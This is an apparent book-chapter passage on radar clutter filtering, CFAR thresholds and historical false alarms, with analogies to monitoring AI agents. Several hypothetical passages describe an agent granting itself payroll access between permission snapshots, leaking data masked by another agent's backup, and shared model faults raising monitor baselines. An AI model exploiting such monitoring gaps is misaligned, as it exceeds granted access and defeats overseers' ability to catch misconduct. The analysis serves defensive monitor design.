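Suppose an aircraft flies a straight course at 300 mph and passes ten miles from the chapter's radar. While it is far away and flying almost straight at the radar, the filter's response is close to its maximum. When the angle between its course and the line to the radar reaches about 47 degrees, its radial speed has dropped to 206 mph and it briefly vanishes. It reappears, then fades again as it nears its closest point. For about 24 seconds around that point, its radial speed is below 30 mph, so the filter weakens it at least as much as the storm in the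 table. An antenna turning six times a minute would sweep past it two or three times in those 24 seconds. An aircraft circling the radar at a constant distance would stay hidden the whole time.

Conventional MTI still had this fault after mercury tubes were replaced. Cartledge (1977) tested a newer processor for air traffic control, the Moving Target Detector, and found that it kept track of aircraft crossing the beam at a right angle, while conventional MTI lost them.

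### Clutter that moves

The opposite failure is clutter that gets through. According to *Coherent Radar* (1997), the introduction to a journal issue from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, natural objects such as trees and islands return echoes of fairly steady phase, but weather is an important exception. The Radiation Laboratory had put numbers on the difference. H. Goldstein measured how much various echoes changed from pulse to pulse, and the chapter extrapolated the results to other pulse rates. At 9.2 cm, the change was weaker than the whole echo by the following number of decibels:

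| Clutter | 500 pulses a second | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderstorm | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Sea | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Woodland in a 25 mph wind | 34 | 39 | 46 |

A larger number means a steadier echo, which cancels better. At 500 pulses a second, the changing part of a thunderstorm's echo has nearly a third of the echo's total power, compared with about 0.04% for woodland. Trunks and rocks stay still even when the leaves are moving, but a storm or a rough sea has no fixed part. Sending pulses more often helps because raindrops and waves have less time to move between pulses.

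These figures cover only how parts of the clutter move relative to one another. A storm also moves as a whole, and this matters more for the chapter's radar. At 2,000 pulses a second, a thunderstorm's internal motion would leave a residue 17 decibels below the original echo, but its movement at 30 mph leaves one only 7 decibels below. Cutting the storm's echo by 20 decibels, to a tenth of its amplitude, would require a first blind speed of about 900 mph, which means a wavelength of around a metre at an ordinary pulse rate. The chapter therefore concludes that microwave radars can hardly weaken storm echoes by more than about 10 decibels.

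Real storms did not always follow the formula. Observers often saw reductions of 10 decibels or more on a 10 cm set, but sometimes part of a storm's echo hardly weakened, even though the wind was blowing across the beam and the filter should have worked well. Muehe (1973) later gave the spread of speeds within weather clutter as about 17 knots, around an average that changes with the wind and the direction of the antenna. The same rain can therefore appear still when the antenna points one way and moving when it points another. In Clark's measurements, the Doppler shifts of rain sometimes overlapped those expected from aircraft, and a Doppler filter alone cannot separate two things with the same shift.

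Ships within the horizon stayed visible through a filter that removed clouds, even though ships and clouds move at about the same speed. The chapter explains that the ships' echoes were so much stronger that they still showed up well after losing 10 decibels. This protection depends on the ship's size and would be much weaker for a periscope or a small boat. A balloon drifting with the wind, like the one that crossed the United States in 2023, has neither a strong echo nor a distinctive speed to protect it.

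A 10 cm MTI radar near Boston, sending 300 pulses a second, cancelled the echoes from hills and buildings but still showed many thousands of others that the engineers found hard to explain. Their number rose just after sunset. The chapter suggests that they might have been birds.

The filter's response makes this more plausible. The engineers built it to remove stationary objects, but they unintentionally made it especially sensitive to birds. At a wavelength of 10 cm and 300 pulses a second, the first blind speed is about 34 mph and the response is strongest at 17 mph, a reasonable speed for a bird flying partly across the beam.

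By 1974, radar engineers listed birds among the standard kinds of clutter. In *Digital Signal Processor for Air Traffic Control Radars*, Muehe (1974) explains "angels", the old name for unexplained echoes, as bird flocks. The designers of Sentinel, a 1950s warning radar for the Arctic, had already planned for birds. In a note within Clark's article, Edwin Key explains that they chose a rate of 500 pulses a second to give a wide range of measurable speeds, so that a filter could reject migrating birds. At Sentinel's wavelength of about 50 cm, the first blind speed was about 280 mph, and the filter's response to a bird flying at 17 mph was near its minimum.

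### Finding an aircraft inside clutter

In practice, some clutter always remains after filtering, which limits how faint a moving aircraft the radar can detect. Engineers measure the filter's performance by its subclutter visibility, the ratio of the clutter's power to that of the weakest moving target the radar can still detect in the same place. A subclutter visibility of 26 decibels means that the radar can detect an aircraft whose echo has one four-hundredth of the power of the clutter around it.

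The chapter's working rule is that a moving target shows if its echo is about 8 decibels stronger than the clutter's pulse-to-pulse change. By this rule and the measurements above, at 500 pulses a second, an aircraft would show over windy woodland even if its echo were 26 decibels weaker than the trees'. Inside a thunderstorm, its echo would have to be 3 decibels stronger than the storm's. The filter therefore helps most over land and hardly at all in thunderstorms, where a crew might need it just as much.

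The radar's sweep also causes some of the change. As the beam moves over a hillside, trees and rocks enter and leave it, so the combined echo changes even on a windless day. This effect depends on how many pulses the radar sends while the antenna turns through one beamwidth. Dividing that number by four gives the best ratio of clutter to target amplitude that the sweep allows.

With a one-degree beam and 720 pulses a second, an antenna turning once a minute sends 120 pulses per beamwidth, and its rotation limits subclutter visibility to about 30 decibels. The limit falls to 14 decibels at six turns a minute and to zero at thirty, where the aircraft's echo has to be as strong as the clutter. But at one turn a minute, an aircraft flying at 240 mph covers four miles between scans. Small drifts in the equipment also limit subclutter visibility, to about 26 decibels in a well-designed set. Page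 reported a similar consensus among American laboratories, of 20 to 30 decibels.

Flight tests in the 1950s were more encouraging about ground clutter. Clark and colleagues surveyed twelve small radar sites in New England, picked the one with the largest and most heavily obscured area, and flew a medium bomber over it. They struggled to find anywhere that hid the bomber for more than one or two turns of the antenna. They concluded that the most intense echoes came from small objects such as tall buildings and water towers, so the radar could still follow a large aircraft through the area. The test did not show how well the radar could follow a much smaller aircraft.

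### Why the engineers left a faint residue

According to *Moving-Target Indication*, the best setting leaves a residue that matches ordinary receiver noise in brightness and texture, so that cancelled hills blend into the rest of the screen. The Radiation Laboratory's engineers could have adjusted their sets to leave no trace of the clutter, but they advised against it.

The reason is that engineers made the residue even by using a limiter, a receiver circuit that cuts every strong echo to the same maximum strength. An aircraft over a hill then appears only as a small pulse-to-pulse change in a signal already at the limit. In one of the chapter's examples, the clutter's own changes are about 6% of the limit, so the operator should set the gain so that receiver noise is also about 6%. Both are then just visible, and an aircraft that stands out from either will show.

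Suppose the operator turns up the gain until the noise is several times larger and fills the clear parts of the screen. He then dims the display until the noise is only just visible. The smaller changes over the hills disappear, leaving black "holes" where the clutter used to be. The chapter includes a photograph of the result and describes it as an excessive loss of sensitivity to moving targets in the clutter. An aircraft crossing a hole must return a much stronger echo than the set would otherwise need to detect it.

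An operator could easily mistake a black patch for the cleanest part of the picture. Speckle was useful because it showed that the radar was still sensitive in that area. Turning down the gain to remove the "grass" (background noise on the display) also lost small targets, but it did so everywhere, not only over clutter.

Some later gaps in radar coverage were deliberate. When Lincoln Laboratory began sending radar detections to a computer by telephone line, false detections could overwhelm both the line and the computer. Clark describes a remedy from the time, which was to map any area that produced too many false targets and discard all data from it. This reduced the data to an amount the computer could handle, but left those areas without radar coverage. A suppression rule that closes every alarm from a noisy application leaves the same kind of gap.

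### Choosing what to measure

The MTI circuit measures how far an echo's phase shifts between two pulses, not how fast an aircraft moves through the air. It separates aircraft from hills only because most aircraft shift the phase and hills don't. A filter is safe only to the extent that threats and clutter differ on the variable it uses. The aircraft crossing the beam and the aircraft at a blind speed both give a reading of zero although they are moving fast, while the harmless storm gives a reading of 44%.

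Monitoring by comparison can fail in the same ways. Suppose a detector takes a snapshot of an AI agent's permissions at midnight each day and raises an alarm if they have changed since the night before. If the agent gives itself access to a payroll database at 1 a.m. and removes it at 11 p.m. that night, the two snapshots match, much as echoes from an aircraft at a blind speed return in the same phase. If the agent already had improper access before the first snapshot and keeps it, its permissions don't change, just as the circling aircraft's distance from the radar doesn't change. But a reorganisation that changes 300 permissions in one afternoon sets off 300 alarms.

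Comparing the snapshots more precisely would catch neither agent, just as a better delay line would not reveal an aircraft at a blind speed. Hourly snapshots would catch the first agent unless it finished its work within the hour. The second would still go unnoticed, because finding it requires knowing what access it should have, and comparing snapshots does not show that.

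## How can an alarm threshold follow the background without absorbing the threat?

After a filter has removed the echoes from hills, a radar still needs a rule for how strong an echo must be to count as a detection. Wartime operators applied that rule by hand, turning the gain down in rough seas and up in calm water. Once radars began sending detections to computers, engineers needed a circuit to make the same adjustment. They developed the constant false alarm rate (CFAR) method, which sets the threshold from the surrounding background so that false alarms stay at a chosen rate.

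Finn and Johnson (1968), in *Adaptive Detection Mode with Threshold Control*, calculated how rain affects false alarms without such a circuit. Suppose an engineer fixes the threshold so that the background alone crosses it once in a hundred million tries. If rain then doubles the background power, false alarms become 10,000 times as frequent, typically far more than the radar's data system can handle. Earlier CFAR circuits could not respond to rain because they sampled the receiver's own noise at a time when no echoes were due. Finn and Johnson instead sampled the clutter around the possible target.

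### Averaging the neighbouring cells

The radar divides its range into short intervals called cells and tests them one at a time. It skips one or more guard cells on either side of the cell under test, because a strong target can spill power into them. It then averages the power in the reference cells beyond the guard cells, multiplies the average by a fixed number, and reports a target if the power in the cell under test exceeds the result.

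The multiplier depends on how the background varies. In receiver noise and in most rain, the power in a cell fluctuates around a mean μ, and the chance that it exceeds a level S is e^(−S/μ). If the engineer knew μ, the threshold for a false-alarm probability P would be μ × ln(1/P). In practice the detector has to estimate μ from N reference cells, and the estimate is sometimes too low. Taking this into account, a multiplier α gives

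P = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

The mean has dropped out of the formula, so the false-alarm rate is the same in drizzle as in a downpour. Solving for the multiplier gives

α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 reference cells and P of 1 in 10,000, the multiplier is about 12.5. If the background has a mean power of 1, the threshold is also about 12.5, and a target of power 50 is well above it. An engineer who knew the background exactly could use a threshold of 9.2, so with an estimate from 16 cells, a target must be about a third stronger to cross the threshold. With 100 cells the multiplier falls to 9.6, which fits Finn and Johnson's finding that 100 cells work almost as well as perfect knowledge.

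The guard cells keep a target from raising the threshold it is tested against. If the target of power 50 spilled 30 into each adjacent cell, and the detector used those two cells as references, the threshold would rise to about 58 and the detector would miss the target.

### How a strong echo masks a weaker one

Suppose one of the 16 reference cells holds a second aircraft, with an echo of power 100. The average rises from 1 to about 7.2 and the threshold to about 89, so the detector no longer reports the target of power 50. This is masking, the loss of a real target because another strong signal, or the target itself, has raised the threshold. Levanon, in *Radar Principles*, says the stronger echo "captures" the threshold.

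Lowering the false-alarm probability P makes masking worse. In the example, each reference cell adds 0.78 times its own power to the threshold. If the engineer lowers P to one in a million, the multiplier becomes 21.9 and each cell adds 1.37 times its own power, so two equally strong aircraft in each other's reference cells hide each other, however strong they are. *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* (Rohling, 1983) reports the same result for a closely related detector with 16 cells.

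Using more cells reduces the strong echo's effect on the threshold. With 100 cells and the original P, the echo of power 100 raises the threshold only to about 19. Finn and Johnson put the loss from a second target at about 1 decibel in their worst case with 100 cells. But the background must be uniform across all the cells. With a one-microsecond pulse, each cell is about 150 metres long, so 100 cells cover 15 km, which is wider than many rain showers.

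The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that compares AI agents with one another. Suppose it raises an alarm when an agent sends more than 12.5 times as much data as the average of 16 similar agents. If one of the 16 is running a legitimate backup and sends 100 times the usual amount, another agent could leak 50 times the usual amount without setting off an alarm, even though nobody has closed an alarm or written a suppression rule.

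### Ranking instead of averaging

Rohling proposed sorting the reference cells from weakest to strongest and using one of them as the estimate of the background. He recommended a cell about three quarters of the way up, such as the 12th of 16. A strong echo goes to the top of the list, above the chosen cell, so its exact strength doesn't affect the estimate.

Rohling's formulas give a multiplier of about 11.1 for the 12th cell when P is 1 in 10,000. That cell averages 1.3 times the mean power, so the threshold averages about 14.4. When the echo of power 100 fills one of the 16 cells, the 12th cell is the 12th of the 15 clean ones, and the average threshold rises only to about 16.5. The detector still reports the target of power 50.

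The drawback of ranking is a slightly higher threshold when the background is clean, 14.4 instead of 12.5, or about 0.6 decibels. At the stricter false-alarm rate of one in a million, Rohling gives a loss of 0.9 decibels with 16 cells and 0.5 with 32. He argued that a ranking detector could use more cells because it copes better with an uneven background. A ranking detector with 32 cells can detect a target about 0.6 decibels weaker than an averaging detector with 16 can.

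Ranking tolerates only a limited number of strong echoes. Four of the 16 cells rank above the 12th, which sets the threshold, so the detector can ignore up to four strong echoes. With four echoes of power 100 among the reference cells, the threshold averages about 34, still low enough to find the target. With a fifth, the 12th cell contains an echo, and the threshold jumps to about 1,100. Averaging would give about 400 with the same five echoes, so ranking raises the threshold more than averaging does once its limit is exceeded.

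### The edge of a rain area

Both methods have trouble where the background changes abruptly. Suppose half the 16 reference cells lie in clear air with power 1 and half in rain with power 10. The average is 5.5 and the threshold about 68. If the cell under test is in the clear air just outside the rain, the radar misses the target of power 50. If the cell is just inside the rain, the threshold should be about 125, and at 68 the rain sets off about 55 times as many false alarms as the engineer chose.

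Ranking gives nearly the same threshold here, about 70, because the 12th cell now lies in the rain. An adaptive threshold still does much better than a fixed one. In the worst case that Finn and Johnson examined, with about half the cells outside the clutter, doubling the clutter's power raised false alarms by a factor of less than 40, compared with 10,000 for a fixed threshold.

A third version, "greatest-of", averages the cells on each side separately and uses the higher average. Tonguz and Kassam (1990), in *The Variably Trimmed Mean CFAR Detector for Nonhomogeneous Background*, compared all three using 24 reference cells, with each set for a false-alarm rate of 0.001. In the test at the clutter edge, half the cells lay in clutter about ten times as strong as the noise. In the tests with several targets, the targets were equally strong, averaging about 30 times the background.

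| Method | False-alarm rate at the edge | Target found, three others nearby | Target found, four others nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.021 | 34% | 26% |
| Ranking (21st of 24) | 0.013 | 64% | 41% |
| Greatest-of | 0.004 | 28% | 22% |

With no other targets nearby, their formula puts averaging's detection rate at about 78%. With three other targets, ranking's detection rate falls much less than averaging's, but it drops sharply with a fourth, because only three cells rank above the 21st. Greatest-of controls false alarms best at the edge because it always uses the stronger side, which also makes it mask the most targets. Tonguz and Kassam designed a detector that discards extreme cells and averages the rest, but they describe its improvement over ranking as minor. An engineer therefore has to decide whether a neighbouring target or a change in the weather is more likely.

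### Comparing a cell with its own past

A radar that scans the same area repeatedly can avoid the edge problem by comparing each cell with a stored record of its own earlier echoes, called a clutter map. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Research on a Novel Clutter Map Constant False Alarm Rate Detector* that the classic version updates its estimate of the background after every scan, giving recent scans the most weight. A boundary between rain and clear air no longer matters as long as it stays in the same place.

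This method is weak against a target that also stays in the same place. Suppose the estimate moves one eighth of the way towards the latest echo after each scan, and the multiplier is again 12.5. When a target of power 50 arrives in a cell with a background of 1, the detector reports it on the first scan. The target's echo then raises the estimate to about 7.1 and the threshold to about 89, so the detector misses the target from the second scan onwards.

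Xu and colleagues reduce this effect by processing eight cells together, leaving the strongest echoes out of the background estimate and compressing the differences in strength among the rest. After two targets had stayed in the area for 30 scans, the calculated chance of detection was about 84% with the compression and 50% without it. In a clean background, the compression lowered the chance of detection from 92% to 89%.

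Many monitors outside radar can compare a reading only with earlier ones. Makovetskyi and Thomsen (2026), in *Restoring CFAR Validity for Single-Channel IoT Sensor Streams*, simulated small perimeter sensors that each produce a single stream of readings. They cut each stream into frames of 1.28 seconds and compared each frame's total energy with that of 32 earlier frames. Averaging the earlier frames and ranking them both detected every event, but about 97 of every 100 alarms were false. The target was one false alarm per 1,000 frames, or about three an hour, but each sensor produced about 43 clusters of false alarms an hour with averaging and 37 with ranking.

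The multiplier was wrong for this kind of data because its formula assumes that the background power in a single cell varies widely, while the total energy of the 128 readings in a frame hardly varies. The threshold was about 54 standard deviations above the ordinary noise, which effectively never reached it. Electrical interference with occasional extreme values did reach it, so the false-alarm rate depended on that interference, not on the chosen P. Switching from averaging to ranking made little difference because both methods used the same unsuitable measurement.

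Makovetskyi and Thomsen's own detector splits each frame into frequencies and keeps only the six narrow bands where events occur. It then compares the strength of each band with the median over 64 frames. In the simulation, it found at least 99.97% of events with no false alarms. The comparison somewhat favours this detector, because its bands matched the simulated events and the older detectors ran at their published settings. With a higher threshold, the averaging and ranking detectors could have found nearly all events with roughly one false alarm an hour per sensor.

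The median stays close to the background level with up to 31 unusual frames out of 64, or about 40 seconds of disturbance. The simulated events lasted five seconds, well below that limit. An event lasting several minutes would gradually become part of the background, as a stationary target does in a clutter map.

### Updating the threshold only after successes

Another way to keep threats out of the background is to find out which examples were harmless and learn only from those. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested this on robots controlled by AI models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A monitor reads the model's internal activity, gives each moment of a task a risk score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. After each attempt, or episode, the monitor is told only whether the robot succeeded.

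The researchers wanted false alarms on 10% of successful episodes. The threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.045 after a successful episode that sets off an alarm and falls by 0.005 after one that does not. These steps balance when one successful episode in ten sets off an alarm. Failed episodes leave the threshold unchanged, since an alarm during a failed episode is never false.

They also tried the same rule with every episode included. In simulation, the two versions gave these results:

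| Threshold updated after | Successes that set off an alarm | Failures that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 0.005 | 0.294 |
| Successful episodes only | 0.082 | 0.941 |

Judging by false alarms alone would favor the version that missed 70% of the failures. Its rule required it to raise an alarm on one episode in ten, whatever the outcome. Between 17% and 78% of the episodes failed, depending on the lighting, the objects and other conditions. If a third failed overall, then alarms on 29% of the failures and 0.5% of the successes add up to about 10% of all episodes. Real failures had brought the alarms up to the 10% limit, so the rule raised the threshold to prevent more.

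The comparison between the two rules is convincing, but the 0.941 figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes alarms raised very late. In simulation, every failed episode ran until the time limit, so, as Jadhav and colleagues note, a clock alone could have flagged every failure on these tasks at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. On their main test, the monitor flagged 48% of failures in less time than the fastest successful episode took to finish.

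The method also struggled when lighting and object colours changed together, with false alarms rising to between 19% and 37% of successes. Failures were common in these conditions, which left fewer successes to learn from. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate over a long run, not how many failures the monitor finds.

A threshold can separate failures from successes only if the monitor's score tends to be higher for failures. On 434 recorded runs of real robots, a monitor that stopped learning before the task or model changed scored a failure above a success only about 54% of the time after the change, compared with 50% for guessing. Updating the last layer of the monitor's network after every run, including failures, raised this to about 66%. Training the score requires examples of both outcomes, but the threshold can be set from successes alone. The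 real-robot streams had too few runs to test the threshold itself.

### Where would an AI monitor get clean examples?

The fix that worked for the robots depends on a label that most AI sessions do not have. A robot's success is usually easy to check, because the block is either on the stack or not. But an AI agent may leak a password while completing a user's task, and the log would still record a success.

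Wrong labels would weaken this method. Suppose 33 of 100 episodes fail, but seven of those failures are labeled as successes. The monitor then learns its threshold from 74 supposedly clean episodes and allows alarms on about seven of them. The seven mislabeled failures tend to have high scores, so they take up most of that allowance. The threshold rises, and some of the other failures score below it. Jadhav and colleagues tested wrong outcomes only in the part of the monitor that calculates the score, which then ranked failures less well. The threshold was still set using the correct outcomes.

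The easiest substitute for a label is to treat every session that raised no alarm as clean. One of the older detectors in Makovetskyi and Thomsen's comparison updates its background this way. But those sessions include every missed threat, so each miss makes the next threat of its kind look more normal. Alarms that reviewers have closed are better evidence, but reviewers make mistakes too. The AI agent tested in *SIR-Bench* missed a few real threats, and a monitor that learned from its decisions would count them as background. A suppression rule learned from closed alarms would have the same fault.

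A company could also run its agents on test tasks it has written and checked itself. It could be fairly sure these sessions were clean, but they would not resemble the traffic after a launch or a change of model, which is when the threshold most needs adjusting.

Labels may hardly matter for a threshold shared by all users. If ten sessions in a million are real threats, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one. The robots' threshold went wrong because failures were common. But a shared threshold does not adapt to the habits of individual users or agents, and a separate threshold for each agent brings back the problem of the clutter map, because an agent that misbehaves every day supplies most of its own reference sessions.

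Comparing the agent with others that do the same work avoids this, and a ranked threshold can still work if a few of the others are misbehaving too. The comparison fails when they all share a fault. Suppose a hundred agents run on the same model, and an update makes them all copy ten times as much confidential data into their replies. The background rises tenfold, the threshold rises with it, and the number of alarms stays the same, as it would for a radar in heavier rain. A fixed limit on the amount of confidential data in a reply could catch the fault on the first day, but it would also trigger alarms whenever the agents had a legitimate reason to exceed it.

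## When has a real threat been filtered out or explained away?

### Opana Point, 7 December 1941

An Army radar at Opana Point, at the northern end of Oahu, detected the Japanese aircraft about 50 minutes before they attacked Pearl Harbor. At 7:02 a.m. they were 136 miles away, and their echo was unusually large. The crew reported it to an officer, who decided it was harmless.

The radar had been at Opana for about two weeks, and on Sundays its crew ran it only from 4 to 7 a.m., mostly for practice. That morning Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott left it on after seven because their truck to breakfast had not arrived. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's 1944 *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, Lockard recalls that the echo looked like a main pulse, the mark the transmitter's own pulse makes on the scope. He suspected a fault and checked the equipment. He found nothing wrong and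 concluded that the echo was a flight of aircraft, the largest group he had ever seen on the screen.

The two men's accounts differ over how quickly they reported it. Lockard remembered calling when the aircraft were at 132 miles, which would have been only a minute or two later. Elliott told a congressional inquiry in 1946 (Joint Committee, *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*) that Lockard at first saw no need to report anything after seven, and that they took seven or eight minutes to decide to telephone. Nobody answered the direct line to the information centre at Fort Shafter because the plotters, who marked the radar reports on a board, had gone to breakfast. Elliott then tried the ordinary line, and the switchboard operator found the only officer there.

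The officer who took the call was Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. According to the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, given in the weeks after the attack, he had seen the board in use only once before and had very little idea of his duties. No controller was there to supervise him. He estimated that the call came at about 7:20 and remembered hearing that there seemed to be a large number of aircraft. He thought for a moment, then told the operator not to worry about it.

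Tyler thought the echo came from B-17 bombers flying in from the American mainland, because he had heard a radio station on the air on his way to work early that morning and took it as a sign that they were coming. A flight of B-17s was in fact due that morning, though nobody had told him. The echo lay almost due north, the wrong direction for aircraft from California, but Tyler supposed that the bombers were off course and perhaps working out some problem. The aircraft might also have belonged to the Navy, which usually kept its movements secret. Anyone who allowed for lost bombers and unannounced naval exercises could have explained away almost any echo.

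It was also a sensible first guess. Opana's crew had often tracked aircraft before, including, by Lockard's account, patrols, the Clipper airliner and training flights. Speed would not have settled the question. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* says that the men followed the aircraft until about 7:40, when the planes were roughly 20 miles away. That works out at about 180 mph, a plausible speed for bombers from either side. The group's size and direction fitted badly, and Tyler could have checked both by telephoning to ask how many bombers were due and from where.

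At about 20 miles, the aircraft's echo disappeared into clutter from the mountains behind the radar, but Tyler had already dismissed the alarm. Shortly before eight, he heard a noise, went outside and saw what he took to be Navy bombers practising over Pearl Harbor.

The alarm stayed on record after Tyler dismissed it. Elliott and Lockard took their log back to camp to show off the long range they had achieved, and a draughtsman at the information centre had plotted the track. Once the attack began, that track was valuable evidence of where the aircraft had come from. A member of the Roberts Commission asked Tyler why he had not passed it on at once. He replied that the record was there, and that in the confusion it had not occurred to him. He recalled telling a more senior officer later, but was unsure which one.

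The harm caused by the mistake is uncertain. If Tyler had raised the alarm at 7:20, the defenders would have had about 35 minutes, enough for ships' crews to man their guns. But he testified that nobody was standing by that morning, so perhaps only a few fighters would have been in the air in time.

An analyst who closes an alarm as a probable security test is making the same kind of guess. The analyst needs a list of that day's planned tests to recognise an alarm that didn't come from one.

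### The Battle of the Pips

The US Navy made the opposite mistake off Kiska, an island in the Aleutians west of Alaska, in July 1943. Japan held the island with more than 5,000 men, and American ships and aircraft were blockading it. *Radio Intelligence in Japanese and American North Pacific Naval and Air Operations*, a history in the journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, reports that on about 21 July the Pacific Fleet's headquarters warned of a large Japanese supply or evacuation run, due on the 26th. The warning was correct about the plan, but the Japanese were delayed.

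American commanders were therefore expecting ships. In the summary *The Aleutians Campaign, 1942–43*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes that a flying boat reported a radar contact with seven ships south-west of Attu, the next large island, on 23 July. A force of battleships and cruisers moved to intercept. Just after midnight on the 26th, the battleship *Mississippi* reported contacts 15 miles away, and radars on another battleship and two cruisers showed them too. The ships opened fire at 0013. By 0044, when the contacts had vanished and Rear Admiral Robert Giffen ordered a ceasefire, the battleships had fired 518 heavy shells and the cruisers another 487. A search the next morning found no wreckage.

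The cruiser *San Francisco* and all the destroyers had seen nothing on their radars, which was one good reason to doubt the echoes. Lookouts, however, reported enemy star shells, torpedo wakes and lights. The Navy's manuals recommended lookout reports as one check on a doubtful echo, but these lookouts already believed they were in a battle, and their own side's guns were firing. Their reports therefore increased confidence without adding independent evidence.

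Nobody has settled what the pips were. According to *Evacuation from Kiska* (2022), a detailed account based largely on Japanese official histories, the force's radar officer suggested they were echoes from Amchitka, an island about 180 km away. A temperature inversion, in which warm air lies over cold, can bend radar waves along the sea far beyond the usual horizon. For Amchitka to appear at 15 nautical miles, its echoes would have had to arrive after the radar sent its next pulse, as second-sweep echoes, and the radar would have had to send about 985 pulses a second. At 800 pulses a second, it would have measured the true distance.

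This could explain why some ships saw the pips and others did not. It also means that every radar that showed them at that range needed nearly the same pulse rate, since otherwise the pips would have appeared at a different distance.

The main rival explanation is birds. Cox mentions flocks of migrating petrels. The encyclopedia article *Battle of the Pips* credits a similar idea to the author Brian Garfield, who relied on a 1991 analysis by George Fulton, the captain of a crab-fishing boat. Fulton thought the radar echoes came from shearwaters, seabirds that gather on the water in large "rafts". According to the wartime manuals, radar could be expected to detect birds only at short range, so a flock would have to be exceptionally dense to show at 15 miles. *Battle of the Pips* also lists electrically charged clouds and Japanese submarines, possibly towing decoys, as suggested explanations.

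### Did the false alarm help the Japanese escape?

The real Japanese ships reached Kiska in thick fog on 28 July by American dates, took 5,183 men aboard in 55 minutes and left without the Americans noticing. Cox links this to the first radar contact, because the two destroyers guarding Kiska's harbour left to chase it and "unintentionally cleared the way". The dates make that doubtful as a full explanation. *Softening Up Kiska*, a chapter of the Navy's own wartime narrative, says that destroyers kept up the blockade from 8 June except on 23 and 24 July. If so, they were back in place three days before the evacuation.

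The shooting is a more likely link. *Evacuation from Kiska* says that while the Japanese were loading, the American fleet, except for one destroyer, was about 200 km to the south-east, replacing shells and fuel. Ships that had just fired about 1,000 shells at nothing would have needed to restock. But much the same force had also bombarded Kiska on 22 July, and it would have had to refuel eventually. The false alarm probably widened the gap in the fleet's coverage or brought it forward, though nobody has shown that the fleet would otherwise have been in position.

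Storms and fog also helped the Japanese by stopping air searches of Kiska from 27 to 29 July. The evacuation force had waited for such weather, and had repainted a funnel on one of its cruisers to make the ship look American. On the way out, the force passed about 2 km from an American submarine and heard no radio report from it, perhaps because the submarine's crew mistook the ships for American ones. The fog caused false alarms on both sides. As the Japanese approached the harbour, the cruiser *Abukuma* fired four torpedoes at what turned out to be a small island.

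A fleet has limited ships, shells and time, so responding to one false alarm can leave it less able to deal with a real one. The same is true of a team that reviews AI alarms.

The Americans then explained away evidence that Kiska was empty. As *Radio Intelligence in Japanese and American North Pacific Naval and Air Operations* recounts, photographs from 4 August showed 30 unfilled bomb craters and vehicles in the same places as on 27 July. Several landing barges were gone. The Navy's radio unit had heard nothing from the island since the evening of the evacuation. But pilots reported light gunfire from the ground, and an Army unit reported that Kiska's radio was still working.

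Two generals proposed sending scouts ashore first, but Rear Admiral Thomas Kinkaid went ahead with the full landing on 15 August. About 34,000 American and Canadian troops invaded an island with no enemy on it. Accidental shootings in the fog killed 24 men by that history's count, or 17 by Cox's.

### Slow objects and NORAD's velocity gates

People saw the echoes at Opana and Kiska and misjudged them, but a filter may have removed the echoes of some Chinese surveillance balloons before anyone could see them. One such balloon crossed much of North America in late January and early February 2023 before an American fighter shot it down over the Atlantic. General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that monitors the continent's airspace, acknowledged that NORAD had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons and called this a "domain awareness gap".

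He explained part of the technical background a few days later. DefenseScoop's *NORAD adjusts radar 'gates' to sharpen detection of anomalous objects* (2023) quotes him as saying that radars "essentially filter out information based on speed". Operators set what he called velocity gates, which remove slow clutter by discarding echoes below a chosen speed. They could also filter by altitude. If radars showed everything "from zero speed up to, say, 100", he said, operators would see a lot more information.

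The gates worked like a rule for suppressing slow echoes, and the settings suited the threats that NORAD had in mind. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, told a parliamentary committee that the sensors had been looking for long-range aircraft and that NORAD had also worked on detecting cruise missiles.

This shows how a balloon could go unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that the gates filtered out the earlier ones. NORAD detected the 2023 balloon before it changed the settings, so either the gates did not remove it completely or another sensor found it. Pelletier said that NORAD then reviewed its data and adjusted the filter to show slower objects with weaker echoes. He acknowledged that this risked more false contacts from birds or even windblown dust.

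Over the next few days, American fighters shot down three more objects, one off Alaska, one over Canada and one over Lake Huron. VanHerck described them as very small, with very weak radar echoes. Pelletier thought the new settings had probably made these detections possible. But NORAD was also paying closer attention by then. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said one reason for seeing more was "because we're looking for more". Because the settings and the attention changed together, we can't tell from these three detections how much each contributed.

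The new settings did not help anyone identify what the radars found. Kirby noted that pilots had difficulty recognising a small object while flying past it at several hundred miles an hour. Later that week President Biden said that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. One may have been a small balloon that a club in Illinois had lost contact with. The club's forecast put it over the Yukon at about the time a fighter shot down the object there.

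A company that removes a suppression rule after a missed attack can likewise expect its reviewers to see a sudden rise in strange events. Most of these events were probably happening all along, but the reviewers will be especially reluctant to dismiss any of them so soon after the attack.

### Comparing the costs

The usual argument for passing on a doubtful alarm is that a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and p is the chance that the threat is real. Passing the alarm on has the lower expected cost if

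p > F / (F + M)

If a missed air raid does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless alert, an alert is justified whenever the chance of a raid is above about 0.1%. Tyler would therefore have been wrong to dismiss the alarm even if he had been 99% sure that the aircraft were friendly.

The difficulty is that F, the harm done by a false alarm, isn't fixed. One needless alert on a Sunday morning would have deprived Hawaii's defenders of some sleep. An alert for every patrol and training flight would have worn them out within weeks, and they might then have responded slowly to a real attack. F also depends on what people do about the alarm. Asking how many bombers were due would have taken Tyler a few minutes. Giffen's ships fired about 1,000 shells within three quarters of an hour of the first contact, and the fighters in 2023 destroyed objects that nobody had identified. Much of the harm in those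 two cases came from acting before a simpler check had given an answer.

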